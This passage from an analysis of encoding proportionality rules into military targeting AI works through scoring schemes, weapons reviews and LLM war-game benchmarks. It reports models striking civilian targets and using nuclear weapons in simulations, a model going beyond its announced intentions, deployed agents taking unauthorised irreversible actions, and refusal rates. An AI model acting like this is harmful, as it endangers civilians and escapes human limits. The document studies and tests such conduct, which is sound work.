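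Even with these limits, people in places with cameras would get extra protection. To avoid this, the system could assume that every civilian death will become public, so that the valley and the city each have a reputational cost of 20. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test in 1795, arguing that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only in secret. Many civilian deaths do not become public, so the term would be useless for predicting actual reputational costs. A force could still forecast publicity separately and use the forecast to decide how soon to inform its allies or which drone footage to preserve for investigators, as long as the forecast did not affect whom it attacked.

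## Combining prohibitions, permissions and costs

A force needs a rule for combining its prohibitions, its allies' permissions and its estimates of advantage, harm and other costs into one decision. Designers can choose from four main rules, each based on a different assumption about whether the interests involved can be compared.

| Rule | How it chooses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One weighted sum | Adds up all benefits and costs and picks the highest total | Enough of one interest can make up for a loss in any other |
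| Hard constraints, then a weighted sum | Discards forbidden options, then adds up the rest | Some interests can't be traded, but the others can |
| Strict order of priority | Compares options on the most important interest and uses the next one only to break ties | The smallest difference in a higher interest outweighs any difference in a lower one |
| Referral | Sends conflicts and doubtful cases to a person | A person can compare what the program cannot |

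In a hypothetical example, a force wants to destroy an armed group's rocket store. Option X is a large bomb dropped from the force's own aircraft. Option Y is a smaller missile that would harm fewer civilians, but the aircraft carrying it would have to use an ally's runway and cross a province that the host state has closed to foreign aircraft.

### A single score

Suppose the designer uses the formula

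score = advantage − 2 × civilian harm − ally cost − host cost − reputational cost.

The last two columns give the result with this weight of 2 on civilian harm, and with a weight of 3.

| Option | Advantage | Civilian harm | Ally cost | Host cost | Reputational cost | Score, weight 2 | Score, weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
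| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 2, the system picks X, which causes three times as much civilian harm as Y, but with a weight of 3 it picks Y. The ranking changes at 2.5, and the law does not specify whether a designer should enter 2.4 or 2.6.

A sum also treats the factors as independent. But the host state may be angry because the strike killed its citizens, so the score can count the same deaths three times, as civilian harm, harm to the host state and reputational damage.

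Another problem is that a plain sum counts every possible advantage, however unlikely. If killing a senior commander would be worth 1,000 points, a 1 per cent chance that he is in the building adds 10 to the expected advantage, as much as the whole advantage of X. Participants in the 2016 expert meeting that Gisel reports on thought that the size and likelihood of an advantage could compensate for each other to some extent, but suggested that below some level of likelihood, even a huge advantage should not count.

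### Missing consent as a bar

The host cost of 3 in the table is a mistake if the host state has refused to open the province. With a civilian weight of 3, the system would choose Y and fly through closed airspace. If the designer raised the host cost, the system would still make the same error when a target was valuable enough. If the designer enters the missing consent as a hard constraint, the system excludes Y, whatever its score, until the host state agrees.

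That leaves X and holding fire. With a weight of 2, the system now attacks with X, so respecting the host state's airspace has led to more civilian harm. The bar on Y does not make X proportionate, and the force must still test that separately. Because the force must take feasible steps to minimise harm, it should also consider asking the host state to open the province for an hour. A program that deletes forbidden options would give planners no reason to ask. It would be better to keep Y on record with the reason for the bar, and to alert a planner whenever a missing permission rules out an option that would harm fewer civilians than the one selected. Such an alert would be useless if Y used a banned weapon, because nobody could lift that bar.

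The order of the tests also matters. According to participants quoted by Gisel, US forces assess proportionality after they have taken all feasible precautions, while some European forces assess it early and then repeat the test. Some participants worried that the American order makes it easier for a force to conclude that an attack must be proportionate because it has already done all it could to reduce the harm. All agreed that the last step must be a proportionality assessment. Software that follows this rule would test the final version of the attack, even if an earlier version passed.

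### What counts as an advantage

Suppose the host state opens the province but resents having been asked. Y is available again, and the host cost of 3 represents real diplomatic harm. With a weight of 2, X again has the higher score. But if the score included only advantage and civilian harm, Y would win 7 to 4. X wins only because Y would strain relations with the ally and the host state, so the force would harm more civilians to avoid diplomatic trouble.

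The law probably doesn't allow non-military benefits to offset civilian harm. The proportionality rule compares civilian harm with the "concrete and direct military advantage", and Gillard writes that political, economic and other non-military benefits are not relevant. A system that counts them can approve an attack that fails the legal test. For example, an attack might have a military advantage of 2 and a civilian harm of 3, with harm weighted by 2. If the designer adds 6 points because the attack would reassure an ally, the score is 2 − 6 + 6 = 2 and the system attacks. Without those points, the score would be −4.

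The choice between X and Y also falls under the duty to take feasible precautions. Britain and several other states understand "feasible" to mean practicable given all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. A government lawyer might argue that an ally's runway is not practically available if using it would damage the alliance, but that argument is hard to defend once the ally has agreed to lend the runway.

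Lawyers also disagree about how broadly to read "military advantage", and Gisel describes the range of views. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol limits it to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare includes any consequence that directly helps friendly operations or hinders the enemy's. A Pentagon report on the 1991 Gulf War went further and linked the advantage to the full context of a war strategy.

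The difference would matter if Y annoyed the ally so much that it closed its runway the following month. The force would then fly fewer missions, which is a military effect. One participant in the 2016 meeting proposed that a "direct" advantage should follow from the attack in one causal step. The lost runway would not count under that test, because the ally's decision comes in between. Several others rejected the test as too mechanical for the way commanders plan, but even they understood "direct" to mean that the attack itself, rather than some outside cause, must bring about the advantage.

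The participants also discussed an attack on a famous fort where 30 to 40 soldiers were resting. The attack would harm about a dozen civilians. The attackers could not hold the fort for long, but capturing it would raise their morale and bring in recruits. Most participants concluded that prestige was not a concrete and direct military advantage. Some thought the attack might still give an insurgent group a significant advantage by showing that it could strike a stronger enemy.

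Practice does not always follow the narrow reading. Gillard reports that when the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court decided not to investigate North Korea's shelling of a South Korean island, she presumed that the advantage was reasserting control over nearby waters and demonstrating military power. A demonstration of power is close to prestige. A Lawfare commentary argues that "strategic" and "direct" advantages cannot be separated. It classes Israel's crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973 as a direct military advantage, largely because Egypt was sensitive about Israeli tanks advancing on Cairo.

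A designer can avoid much of this dispute by treating the other costs like reputation, as a final check that can only cancel the selected attack. In the example, the system would select Y on military advantage and civilian harm alone. If Y were not worth the strain on the two relationships, the force would hold fire instead of switching to X. The same approach works for lost local support. The experts agreed that this loss matters operationally but hesitated to say that it counts in law. Since the law almost never obliges a force to attack, a commander can call off a strike to preserve local support without settling the legal question.

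### Strict priority

The philosopher John Rawls called a strict ranking of principles a "lexical" order, after dictionaries, which sort words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same. If avoiding civilian harm comes first, Y beats X but holding fire beats both, so the force would never attack where there was any risk to civilians. If military advantage comes first, X beats Y because 10 is more than 9, and X would still win if it harmed 300 civilians.

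Rawls pointed out that a principle can take strict priority only if people can satisfy it fully, since otherwise the principles below it never have any effect. Strict priority therefore suits prohibitions such as the ban on attacking clinics, which a force can comply with completely before it considers everything else. It does not suit the goal of reducing civilian harm, because a force can almost always reduce that harm a little further.

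Strict priority is more plausible within the category of civilian harm. The experts in Gisel's report agreed that civilian lives count for more than civilian property, and one suggested that any commander would destroy 30 shops to spare 10 people. Another thought that very serious property damage could outweigh a single life in some circumstances, but one expert rejected this even for cultural treasures.

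Treating near ties as ties makes a strict order less extreme but can make it incoherent. Suppose a program ranks targets by advantage, treats differences of up to 0.6 as ties, and breaks ties by choosing the target with less civilian harm. Three targets have advantages of 10, 9.5 and 9, and harms of 3, 2 and 1. The second beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third because their advantages differ by 1. The program's choice then depends on which pair it compares first. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this pattern in people's choices in 1969.

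### Options that nobody can rank

Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both, but this does not by itself prevent a comparison. Gillard calls military advantage and incidental harm incommensurable, but points out that commanders compare them constantly and that human rights law similarly weighs individual rights against national security. The comparison is also easier when an attack would stop the enemy from killing civilians, because civilian lives are then on both sides.

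A stronger claim is that some pairs of options have no ranking at all. Joseph Raz proposed a test for this. An experienced officer might think that neither X nor Y is better. If the two were equal, any small improvement to X should make it better. But the officer may still be unable to choose after learning that the advantage of X is 10.1 instead of 10. In that case the options were not equal, although neither was better. Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", while John Broome thinks the word "better" is too vague to settle these cases. Either way, a single score misrepresents the officer's view, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

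A range of weights represents partial agreement better. Suppose everyone responsible agrees that the civilian weight should lie between 2 and 3 but disagrees on the exact value. The system could treat one option as better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. X scores higher than Y at 2 but lower at 3, so the system would leave them unranked. A third option, Z, with an advantage of 9, a civilian harm of 4 and no other costs, scores 1 at the lower weight and −3 at the higher one. It scores lower than X at every weight in the range, so the system can discard it. The economist Amartya Sen used a similar method in 1970 to compare social policies when people's welfare is only partly comparable.

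Someone still has to choose between X and Y. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, as quoted by Gisel, the interests of the civilian population should prevail when there is reason to hesitate. This favours Y. The commentary is not a treaty, but it gives designers a principled default when the numbers don't settle the choice.

### Uncertainty about the weights

A designer might instead treat the right weight as unknown and assign probabilities to its possible values. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that, where ethical theories can be compared, people who are unsure which is true should choose the option with the highest expected value across them. In 2017 Kyle Bogosian proposed building this kind of uncertainty into machines, because people will probably keep disagreeing about ethics.

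Suppose the designer is 60 per cent confident that the civilian weight should be 2, and 40 per cent confident that it should be 3.5. X scores 3 with the first weight and −1.5 with the second, while Y scores 2 and 0.5.

- Expected score of X: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−1.5) = 1.2
- Expected score of Y: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4

Averaging selects Y, but a vote weighted by the designer's confidence in each of the two views would select X by 60 to 40. A designer who is uncertain about ethics therefore also has to choose between these two ways of handling that uncertainty.

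Averaging also breaks down when one view is absolute. A pacifist who holds that no military advantage can justify killing a civilian in effect gives civilian deaths infinite weight. If the designer gives that view even a 1 per cent chance of being right, it dominates every calculation and the system never attacks near civilians. Voting avoids this but ignores how much is at stake under each view. In 2021, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman used simple simulations to test two ways of training software agents under moral uncertainty. They found that the uncertainty curbed some of the extreme behaviour that results from following a single theory, but that the two methods satisfied different requirements. Nobody has shown that such a method would work for military targeting, and it could not replace the legal tests, because a 60 per cent belief that an attack is morally justified does not make it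 lawful.

### Referring cases to a person

A referral rule has to specify what the system sends to a person. Four triggers follow from the examples so far:

- the best option changes within the agreed range of weights;
- the system has no clear answer on whether a permission is valid;
- an estimate of harm or advantage could fall on either side of a limit;
- a missing permission has ruled out a less harmful option.

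The rule also needs a default for when nobody answers, and holding fire is the obvious one. Some armed forces already use a simple version of such a rule. According to Gisel, they rank harm and advantage as low, medium or high in a grid, and refer some combinations to a higher commander. Many of the experts found such grids very useful for supporting a commander's decision, but not for replacing it.

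Some participants objected that referring a decision to a senior officer leaves the problem unsolved, since that officer has no better definition of "excessive". Others replied that senior officers have more information, more staff and more distance from the fighting. They are also less likely to approve a strike just because a team has spent weeks tracking the target. Having to explain the expected advantage to someone else can be useful in itself.

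Workload limits how many targets a force can refer to officers. On a day with 1,000 proposed targets, a system that referred 30 per cent of them for ten minutes each would need 50 hours of officers' time. Commanders would face pressure to narrow the triggers for referral, perhaps by shrinking the agreed range of weights until fewer cases fell inside it. Coalitions can also avoid referral. Participants in the 2016 meeting reported that when one state's forces needed higher approval for a strike, forces from another state without that procedure had sometimes carried it out instead.

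### Who controls the weights

A government could let its programmers, commanders or ministers set the weights, or ask its legislature to approve them. Programmers have the weakest claim, since the weight on civilian harm is a policy on how much harm to accept, and they have no authority to make that policy. Commanders understand the war best, but they are also responsible for winning it, so they might set the weight too low. Ministers could reasonably set a minimum under legal advice and leave commanders free to raise it.

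Weights will change during a war. Casualty thresholds have fallen to zero in some conflicts, and they can also rise in a day, as they reportedly did under the Israeli order of 7 October 2023. Software would apply a change everywhere at once. Lowering the weight from 3 to 2 switches the choice from Y to X in every similar case, and the crews might never learn of it. A force should therefore record who changed a weight, when, why and for how long, and require a higher authority to lower a weight than to raise one.

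A weight set by policy should also be recorded separately from the legal limit. Participants in the meeting Gisel reports on pointed out that if a force's own policy determined what the law required of it, a careful force would be held to a stricter law than a careless one. If the two were combined, a government might hesitate to adopt a weight of 3 for fear of making it a legal duty. Separate entries would also let investigators distinguish an unlawful attack from one that only broke policy.

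Publishing the weights would make them easier to challenge, but an enemy who knew the limit could put just enough civilians beside a target to exceed it. Some of the experts wanted states to release their records of past proportionality decisions after a war, while others feared that future enemies would exploit them. A legislature could examine the weights in a closed session, which would keep them secret, but the public would have to trust its representatives.

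### Harm across thousands of strikes

Even well-chosen weights apply to one strike at a time, as the casualty threshold does, so no decision accounts for a campaign's total deaths. Lubell and Cohen (2020) argue in *Strategic Proportionality* that the law has this gap because IHL assesses attacks individually, while the law on resorting to force is often understood to apply mainly to the decision to start fighting. They propose that the law should require states to weigh the overall harm against their strategic goals throughout a war, but they do not claim that it already does.

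In the *Kupreškić* case (2000), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that a series of attacks, most of them in a grey area between lawful and unlawful, might be unlawful taken together. Gillard finds little if any support for that idea. She thinks repeated high levels of harm are instead a reason to ask whether the attacker is taking the required precautions.

Many states insist that the relevant military advantage is the one expected from "the attack as a whole", for instance from destroying all of an area's air defences. Gillard accepts this where the advantage of one strike depends on the others, provided that the force also adds up the civilian harm across the same strikes. A program could easily compare the advantage of the whole attack with the harm from each strike separately. Suppose destroying 20 radar sites together is worth 100 points, and each strike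 causes 10 points of harm. The program would compare 100 with 10 on 20 occasions, when it should compare 100 with 200.

Constant weights also don't account for how harm builds up. Gillard notes that damage to a water treatment plant matters more if earlier attacks have damaged others. Similarly, losing the last of a district's four clinics leaves people with none, but a system that gives each clinic a fixed value would count that loss the same as the first.

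A system that chooses the best-scoring option can underestimate the harm it will cause, even if its estimates are right on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose a system always has ten ways to attack, each of which would harm three civilians, and its estimate for each is equally likely to be two or four. It picks the option with the lowest estimate, which will almost always be two. After 1,000 strikes, it will have predicted about 2,000 casualties, when the true figure is 3,000.

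A force could respond by setting a limit on total civilian harm for a campaign and giving civilian harm more weight as the total approached that limit. This would require counting the actual harm, which armed forces rarely do well. Staff might also come to treat any harm still below the limit as permitted. A strike that is excessive in itself is unlawful even if the campaign is far below its limit.

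### How far formalisation can go

The best argument that formalisation is possible starts from consistency. Economists have proved that if someone can rank any two options, never ranks options in a circle, and makes trade-offs between some factors without regard to the others, then under mild technical conditions a sum of scores will reproduce all of that person's choices. A commander whose decisions cannot be written this way must be breaking one of these conditions, and critics of formal models would have to explain why that makes the commander wiser rather than merely inconsistent. Zurek and colleagues deny that complexity makes it impossible to write functions that score harm and advantage. A designer also doesn't have to formalise everything, since people can still do the weighing, as Zając suggests.

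Critics can answer that good commanders break the conditions for good reasons. Raz's test suggests that commanders cannot always rank two options. Commanders may also weigh the same fact differently in different situations. The experts in 2016 discussed killing an enemy commander whose fighters would respond with more attacks. Some participants said that these attacks could be an advantage, or even the purpose of the strike, if they drew a hidden enemy into the open. A weight on "more enemy attacks" would then need to change from negative to positive. A designer could add a variable for the commander's plan, but other cases would need other variables. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that the list of variables would never end, because almost any consideration can count for an action in one context and against it in another.

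The critics are more persuasive about choosing between close options, because the designer would have to supply a number that neither the law nor the experts can provide. The case for formalisation is stronger for rejecting options. A system can discard Z using only a range of weights that everyone accepts, and it can discard Y without any weights while the province is closed.

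## Testing whether a system follows the norms it was given

A system can contain all the right rules and still break them. It may misidentify a building, an update may have changed how it classifies vehicles, or a language model that can state a rule may not apply it. Anyone deciding whether to field the system therefore needs evidence of how it behaves, and the law requires states to look for it in the weapons review.

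### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state may not field a weapon whose use would be prohibited in all circumstances, and it must set conditions on one whose use would be prohibited only in some. For example, a reviewer might clear an autonomous weapon for attacks on air-defence radars in open desert but forbid its use in towns.

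Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that reviewers must consider every rule of international law that binds their state, not only IHL. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) write in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that these rules can include human rights law if the state will use the system outside armed conflict, and the law on resorting to force if the system informs decisions about self-defence.

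Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the result. Article 36 doesn't specify who should conduct the review. Some states have standing committees, but a single official could do it, or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander could review complex AI, because reviewers have to understand the training process and the test results, and a commander may have no way to consult the engineers.

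More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined but do review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law.

Buchan also derives a duty to review from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it, as do Goussac and Liivoja. Goussac and Liivoja think this basis suits AI better because it is not limited to new weapons or to the period before a state first uses them. It could cover a decision-support system that nobody classifies as a weapon, or one that changes after a state starts using it.

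States usually have good reasons to keep the results secret. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that they could still publish their procedures, including when they conduct reviews and which standards they apply. This would give an ally some reassurance before it let another state use its runway, but it would not show how often the weapon mistakes civilian homes for military barracks.

### Changes after the review

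Reviewers of a conventional bomb can rely on its measured accuracy, which should be much the same for every bomb of that type, but developers may retrain or update an AI system throughout its service life. Goussac and Liivoja ask how large a change must be before the system counts as new. According to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, the ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again after modifying it in a way that affects its use.

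An enemy can force such changes. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the attacker's sensors stop recognising the tanks. The attacker would want new software within hours. But a classifier that has learned to recognise tanks under tyres might also flag farm trailers loaded with tyres, and the original tests would not have revealed that error.

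A force could keep a fixed set of test scenarios and rerun it after every update. It could then require a new legal review if the results got worse or the update added a new type of target. This would catch old errors that returned, but it would miss the farm trailers unless someone had included them.

Some systems could keep learning in the field without updates from their developers. Lundgren and Wood think such systems almost certainly could not pass the testing required for deployment. The version in use would no longer be the one reviewers tested, and two weapons of the same type could come to behave differently. The simplest solution is to stop the learning before deployment.

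A changed setting can matter as much as new software. If a commander lowers the minimum probability that a target is lawful from 0.99 to 0.95, the code stays the same. But among targets that just meet the minimum, one in 20 would be unlawful instead of one in 100.

Engineers may also compress a language model so it can run on a weapon's own computer. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects legal compliance by storing the numbers inside three small models with fewer bits. When they reduced one model, Llama-3.2-3B, from 16 bits to 4, the share of its decisions that complied with the law fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent, while its average response time fell only from about 27 seconds to 17. Neither version would be fit for use, and larger models, which they did not compress, may lose less. Still, a state that planned to field a compressed model would need to review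 the compressed version itself.

Reviewers may be unable to get the evidence they need. Goussac and Liivoja note that private companies hold much of the test data and expertise, and that trade secrets, classification and fear of liability can limit what they share. Since the legal duty stays with the state, a purchase contract should give the state's reviewers access to the company's test results and the right to run their own tests.

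### Ninety simulated crises

Simulations let researchers observe what a system does over many decisions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with the large language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. Newer models have since superseded all three.

Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, in an aerial conflict that lasted 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose three actions from a list of 30, which included messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Another program summarised the results for the next turn. Drinkall ran each model ten times in each of three regions, the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and kept the rest of the scenario the same.

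Of the 15 strikes, five had military targets, five had dual-use targets such as bridges and ports, and five had civilian ones. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike a simulated casualty value, based on the average deaths in three real attacks. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 210 for a hospital and 221 for a residential area. The idea of using casualty values comes from the casualty thresholds in US doctrine.

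Drinkall used four measures:

- Civilian target rate = strikes on civilian targets ÷ number of simulations.
- Dual-use target rate = strikes on dual-use targets ÷ number of simulations.
- Mean casualty value = sum of the values of all civilian and dual-use strikes ÷ number of those strikes.
- Maximum casualty value = the highest value in each simulation, averaged over all simulations.

All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations. The rate of dual-use strikes is harder to interpret, because such strikes can be lawful.

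| Result | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Across all models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have made the models look more careful than they were later.

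Only some of the differences between models are statistically clear. LLaMA 3.1 clearly made more civilian strikes than Gemini 2.5, and it was more likely than either other model to make at least one. It also had higher mean and maximum casualty values than GPT-4o. The data show no clear difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 on civilian strikes, and the models hardly differed on dual-use targets. Region made little difference overall, although Gemini 2.5 chose 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea.

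Drinkall concludes that a force choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. That seems right, but the measured risk depends heavily on the test. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The breach rates also depend on the length of the simulation. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns can take up to 252 actions, so LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes were about 1.4 per cent of the possible total. The test had no human comparison group, so the results don't show how often officers given the same options would have attacked a hospital.

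The mean casualty value can also fall while harm rises. If a model attacks one hospital and one bridge, the mean is 107.5 and the total is 215. If it then attacks nine more bridges, the mean drops to about 24 while the total rises to 260.

In the simulations, strikes on military targets had no casualty value, so an attack on the ammunition in the grain warehouse would count as harmless no matter how many patients it killed in the clinic. The simulations therefore give evidence about distinction but hardly any about proportionality.

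### Tests of newer models

A model that does well on a legal exam may still act unlawfully. *ARMOR 2025* tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and GPT-4o shared the top score of 95.4 per cent. In Drinkall's simulations, GPT-4o attacked civilian targets about a third of the time. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that recalling a rule when asked about it is much easier than applying it when nobody mentions it.

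Li and colleagues tested the decisions of nine models, rather than their answers about rules, in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the legal constraints 92 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 per cent. The three small models complied between 31 and 38.5 per cent of the time. Across all models, disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. Models that identified the relevant constraint more often also complied more often, so Li and colleagues think most violations occurred because the models did not identify that a rule applied.

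How often a model refused military questions was a poor guide to how well it complied with the norms. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1 per cent, but Claude complied with the norms more often. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet region. A reviewer would therefore have learned least about compliance in the conflicts where the models refused most often.

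These compliance scores depend on checklists that three military lawyers wrote and three language models applied. The three models were also among those being tested, so they may have shared some of the blind spots they were supposed to detect. A checklist also needs a fixed answer on proportionality, where experts often disagree.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated nuclear crises, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

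Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Payne did not score compliance with IHL, so these results don't show how the models would choose targets near civilians. Test conditions can greatly affect the results, however. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A reviewer who tested it only without a deadline would have considered it cautious. Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

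When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had said it would. Asking a model what it would do, or watching it in minor cases, may therefore reveal little about how it would behave in a serious one.

Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that did include people. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Without a similar comparison for targeting, a reviewer cannot tell whether 92 per cent compliance is better or worse than what an ordinary staff would achieve.

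### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system completes 300 test runs without a breach. If its true breach rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

A system with a breach rate of 1 per cent has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of completing 300 independent trials without a breach. If the system passes, the reviewer can therefore rule out breach rates above about 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, but not lower rates. Over 10,000 engagements, a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 100 breaches.

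A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs:

| Independent runs without a breach | Highest breach rate still plausible | Breaches in 10,000 engagements at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But a single breach in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. To show that a weapon attacks a protected site less than once in 10,000 engagements, a force would need about 30,000 runs without a breach. That many runs may be possible in simulation but not in live trials.

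Test runs are rarely independent. If the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times, and the system always makes the same choice in the same scenario, the test contains only 30 independent results and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. In less extreme cases, statisticians use

effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where n is the number of runs, m is the number of repeats per scenario, and r measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 to 1. With r = 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the limit is about 5 per cent.

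Drinkall's results show this kind of clustering. Gemini 2.5 made 27 civilian strikes in 30 simulations, and all 27 occurred in five of them, perhaps because one civilian strike made others more likely. If the strikes had been scattered at random, about 18 simulations would have contained at least one. Because they were clustered, a reviewer who ran only a few simulations could easily have seen none.

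Field conditions may also differ from test conditions. Suppose a system commits no breaches unless its record of a building is out of date, but then attacks wrongly one time in five. If only three of the 300 test runs include an outdated record, the system has a 51 per cent chance of passing without a breach. If 10 per cent of the records in the war zone are out of date, it will commit about 200 breaches in 10,000 engagements, twice the limit that the reviewer calculated.

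The reviewer could run 300 tests with outdated records, which would almost certainly expose the fault. But to calculate an expected number of breaches from the result, the force would need to know how many of its records were outdated. It would also need to have identified outdated records as a danger.

If developers correct a system after each failure and rerun the same scenarios, it will eventually pass them all, whether or not it has improved elsewhere. Reviewers should therefore keep some scenarios secret until the final test. A language model's training data may also include accounts of the cases. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorized, but they could run the stricter of their two checks only on models for which the necessary data was openly available.

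### What the tests leave out

None of these four studies measures whether a model respects an ally's caveats or a host state's consent. In Drinkall's simulations, a model could have bombed a military airbase in a country that had forbidden the attack and still received a perfect score on civilian targets. *ARMOR 2025* comes closest, with questions on the law of neutrality, but these test only knowledge of the rules.

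Payne's models rated one another's credibility, meaning whether a country did what it had announced. A model could therefore improve its rating by carrying out a threat. This is very different from measuring the loss of support that follows civilian deaths.

A scenario that included these interests would have to change some facts while the system was working. For the strike on the grain warehouse, it might include these events:

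| Interest | Event in the scenario | What the test must record | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | The ministry withdraws its permission an hour before the strike | When the ministry sent the message, when the system received it, and the permission status at the moment of attack | Attacking after the message arrives, or when the status is unknown |
| Ally's intelligence | The armed group's leader enters the warehouse | Which images the system used, their caveats, and why it chose that time | Using the images to time the strike so that it kills him |
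| Ally's troops | A patrol with a broken transponder approaches | The patrol's real position, the position the system assumed, and any check it made | Attacking without a feasible check |
| Reputation | A journalist starts filming from the clinic | How the system ranked its options before and after | Switching to an attack that harms more civilians |

The record needs to include both the real situation and the information the system had. Otherwise, investigators could not distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad information. The record should also separate the system's choice from the result. Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks happened this way, so a record of results alone would have made it look as if the model had chosen them.

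Many of these cases have no agreed correct answer. Reviewers can instead run the same scenario twice with one fact changed, and check whether the decision changes as it should. If the ministry has refused permission, making the target ten times as valuable should change nothing. If the system now attacks, it was treating the refusal as a factor to weigh against the target's value. Replacing the civilians near the target with foreign citizens should not change how much weight the system gives their deaths. Such tests can't show that the original decision was right, since a system that attacked the clinic every time would be consistent. But they can reveal errors that lawyers would agree on even if they held different views of proportionality.

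AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in evaluations reported in 2026, and Blycha and colleagues cite incidents in which deployed agents took unauthorised and irreversible actions. Giving an agent limits does not ensure that it stays within them, so reviewers should also test whatever is supposed to stop the weapon when the model fails to follow its instructions. They could make the model request a forbidden attack and check that a separate component blocks it, including when the radio link fails or the permission expires during the attack.

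Allies and host states could write some of the scenarios, because they know how their officials phrase, limit and withdraw permission. They might hesitate, since a realistic scenario would reveal which requests they expect to refuse.

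## What states require of human decision-makers

No treaty requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. Most governments accept that people must keep some judgement or control over these weapons, but they have not agreed on what that involves or whether to make it binding. As of December 2026, the most detailed public rules are therefore national ones, and the United States has published more of its rules than most states have.

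### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last publicly revised in January 2023, sets out US policy. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected.

Much depends on the word "appropriate", and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government defended the vagueness, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and setting. It added that judgement does not require manual control. On this view, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon that then selects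 its own targets. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each target before the weapon fires.

US policy also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request further input. Operators must have training and controls they can readily understand. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, are exempt from this review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for urgent military need.

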